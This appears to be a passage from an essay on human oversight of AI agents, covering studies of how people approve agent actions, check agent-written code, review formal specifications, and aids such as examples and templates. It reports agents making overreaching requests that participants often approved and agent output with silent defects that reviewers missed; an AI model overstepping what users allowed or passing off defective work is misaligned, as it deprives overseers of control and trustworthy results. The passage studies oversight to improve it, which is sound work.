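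Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of participants who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Excluding that action, participants still approved 32% of the overreaching requests when they reviewed every action, 40% when the model referred them, and 61% under their own "ask" rules. The last group is not quite comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" for private data received no requests involving it. Yan also extended recruitment for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. Participants may have been less careful than they would be at home because no real money or data was involved.

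Participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least, so asking them only whether they felt in control would not have revealed the difference between the designs.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and performance among people checking finished work. In a controlled study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident while they missed the silent defects. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. In an earlier study, 12 people accepted plausible output without examining it thoroughly and recognised this only afterwards.

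This qualifies Fok and Weld's argument. A programmer can often verify code by running the right test, so the code is verifiable in their sense, but someone has to think of that test and understand its result. A certificate has an advantage here because its checker always performs the same complete check, whereas people can become overconfident.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight consists of either controlled studies with artificial tasks or conceptual arguments. Little is known so far about how often people catch an agent's mistakes in their own work, with their own money at stake.

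### Leaving the proof to a machine

A sensible division of labour would give people only the work that machines can't do. A recent example is Google DeepMind's verification of parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code helped prove several of the protocol's cryptographic guarantees in a four-week project. DeepMind says that people contributed and reviewed the work at key stages, and that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation made it faster.

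Nobody has to follow every step of a long formal proof if a sound checker has accepted it. People still need to decide whether the statements it proves express what users mean by private messages, and whether the formal description matches the software. DeepMind is publishing both the specification and the proof, so outside cryptographers can examine the statements without having to find a proof themselves.

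The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified. They also examined older versions of Signal, identified flaws that its developers had fixed long ago, and showed that those versions could not pass verification. This is useful evidence about the specification, because an empty one would have accepted the old versions too. But it doesn't show that the specification rules out kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

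The project covered only parts of a protocol, not the whole app, and its reviewers were specialists working on one of the most closely studied protocols in use. A family reading a travel contract has neither advantage. Even specialists may find the job left to people hard, because it requires noticing what a specification wrongly permits, and Siu and colleagues found that people were worst at this.

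### Aids for reviewers

Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to help.

| Aid | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English text or a decision tree instead of a formula | 62 adults | No significant gain in accuracy |
| A clearer name for a logical operator | Students in successive courses | Fewer misunderstandings, on limited data |
| Solutions trained to be easy to check | 75 contractors | More accurate judgements |
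| Standing permission rules | 113 adults | More overreach went ahead |
| Examples of permitted behaviour | Proposed only | |
| A choice between several specifications | Proposed only | |
| Reviewed templates | Proposed only | |

The second row comes from Greenman and colleagues. Students misunderstood an operator called "after", which refers to the next state. The course renamed it "next_state", and later answers suggested that this helped. Small wording changes can therefore matter, even though translating a whole formula into English did not raise accuracy in the test by Siu and colleagues. People reading a translation still have to imagine everything the words allow, which is the difficult part of the task.

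Examples could remove that part. The "formalizer" agents, for instance, would show the family a bad trip that its clauses permit. Siu and colleagues propose showing people example runs next to a specification. Greenman and colleagues suspect that their students would have avoided some errors if the questions had also asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. AWS Greenlight already shows its users sequences of calls that break a rule, though this helps more with finding faults in a system than in the rule.

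This approach has some indirect support. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers Greenman and colleagues had collected on whether a single run satisfied a formula. People did better on these questions than on the capture-the-flag task, which required them to consider all runs. The comparison is loose, because these questions had two possible answers instead of three and the people answering them had studied the logic. A simple, direct test would be to give people travel terms with a gap in them, show half the participants a bad trip that the terms permit, and count how many in each group fix the terms.

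Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of asking whether a single one is valid. This might counter the tendency to say yes, because a person who has to choose can't approve everything. It would work only if at least one option is valid.

Templates would reduce how much each person has to read. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that many contracts cover recurring operations such as payments, document access and bookings, and suggest that reviewed templates can express the familiar requirements. A travel template could require hotel dates to fall within the flight dates, which families tend to forget to specify because it seems too obvious. The family would fill in its budget and minimum rating, and specialists would already have reviewed the rest for all users.

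This makes the specialists' review more important, because a gap in a popular template affects every family that uses it, while a gap in a contract that one family wrote affects only one trip. But a shared template also gives more people a reason to look for gaps, and each family that has a complaint after its trip can help improve the template for the next.
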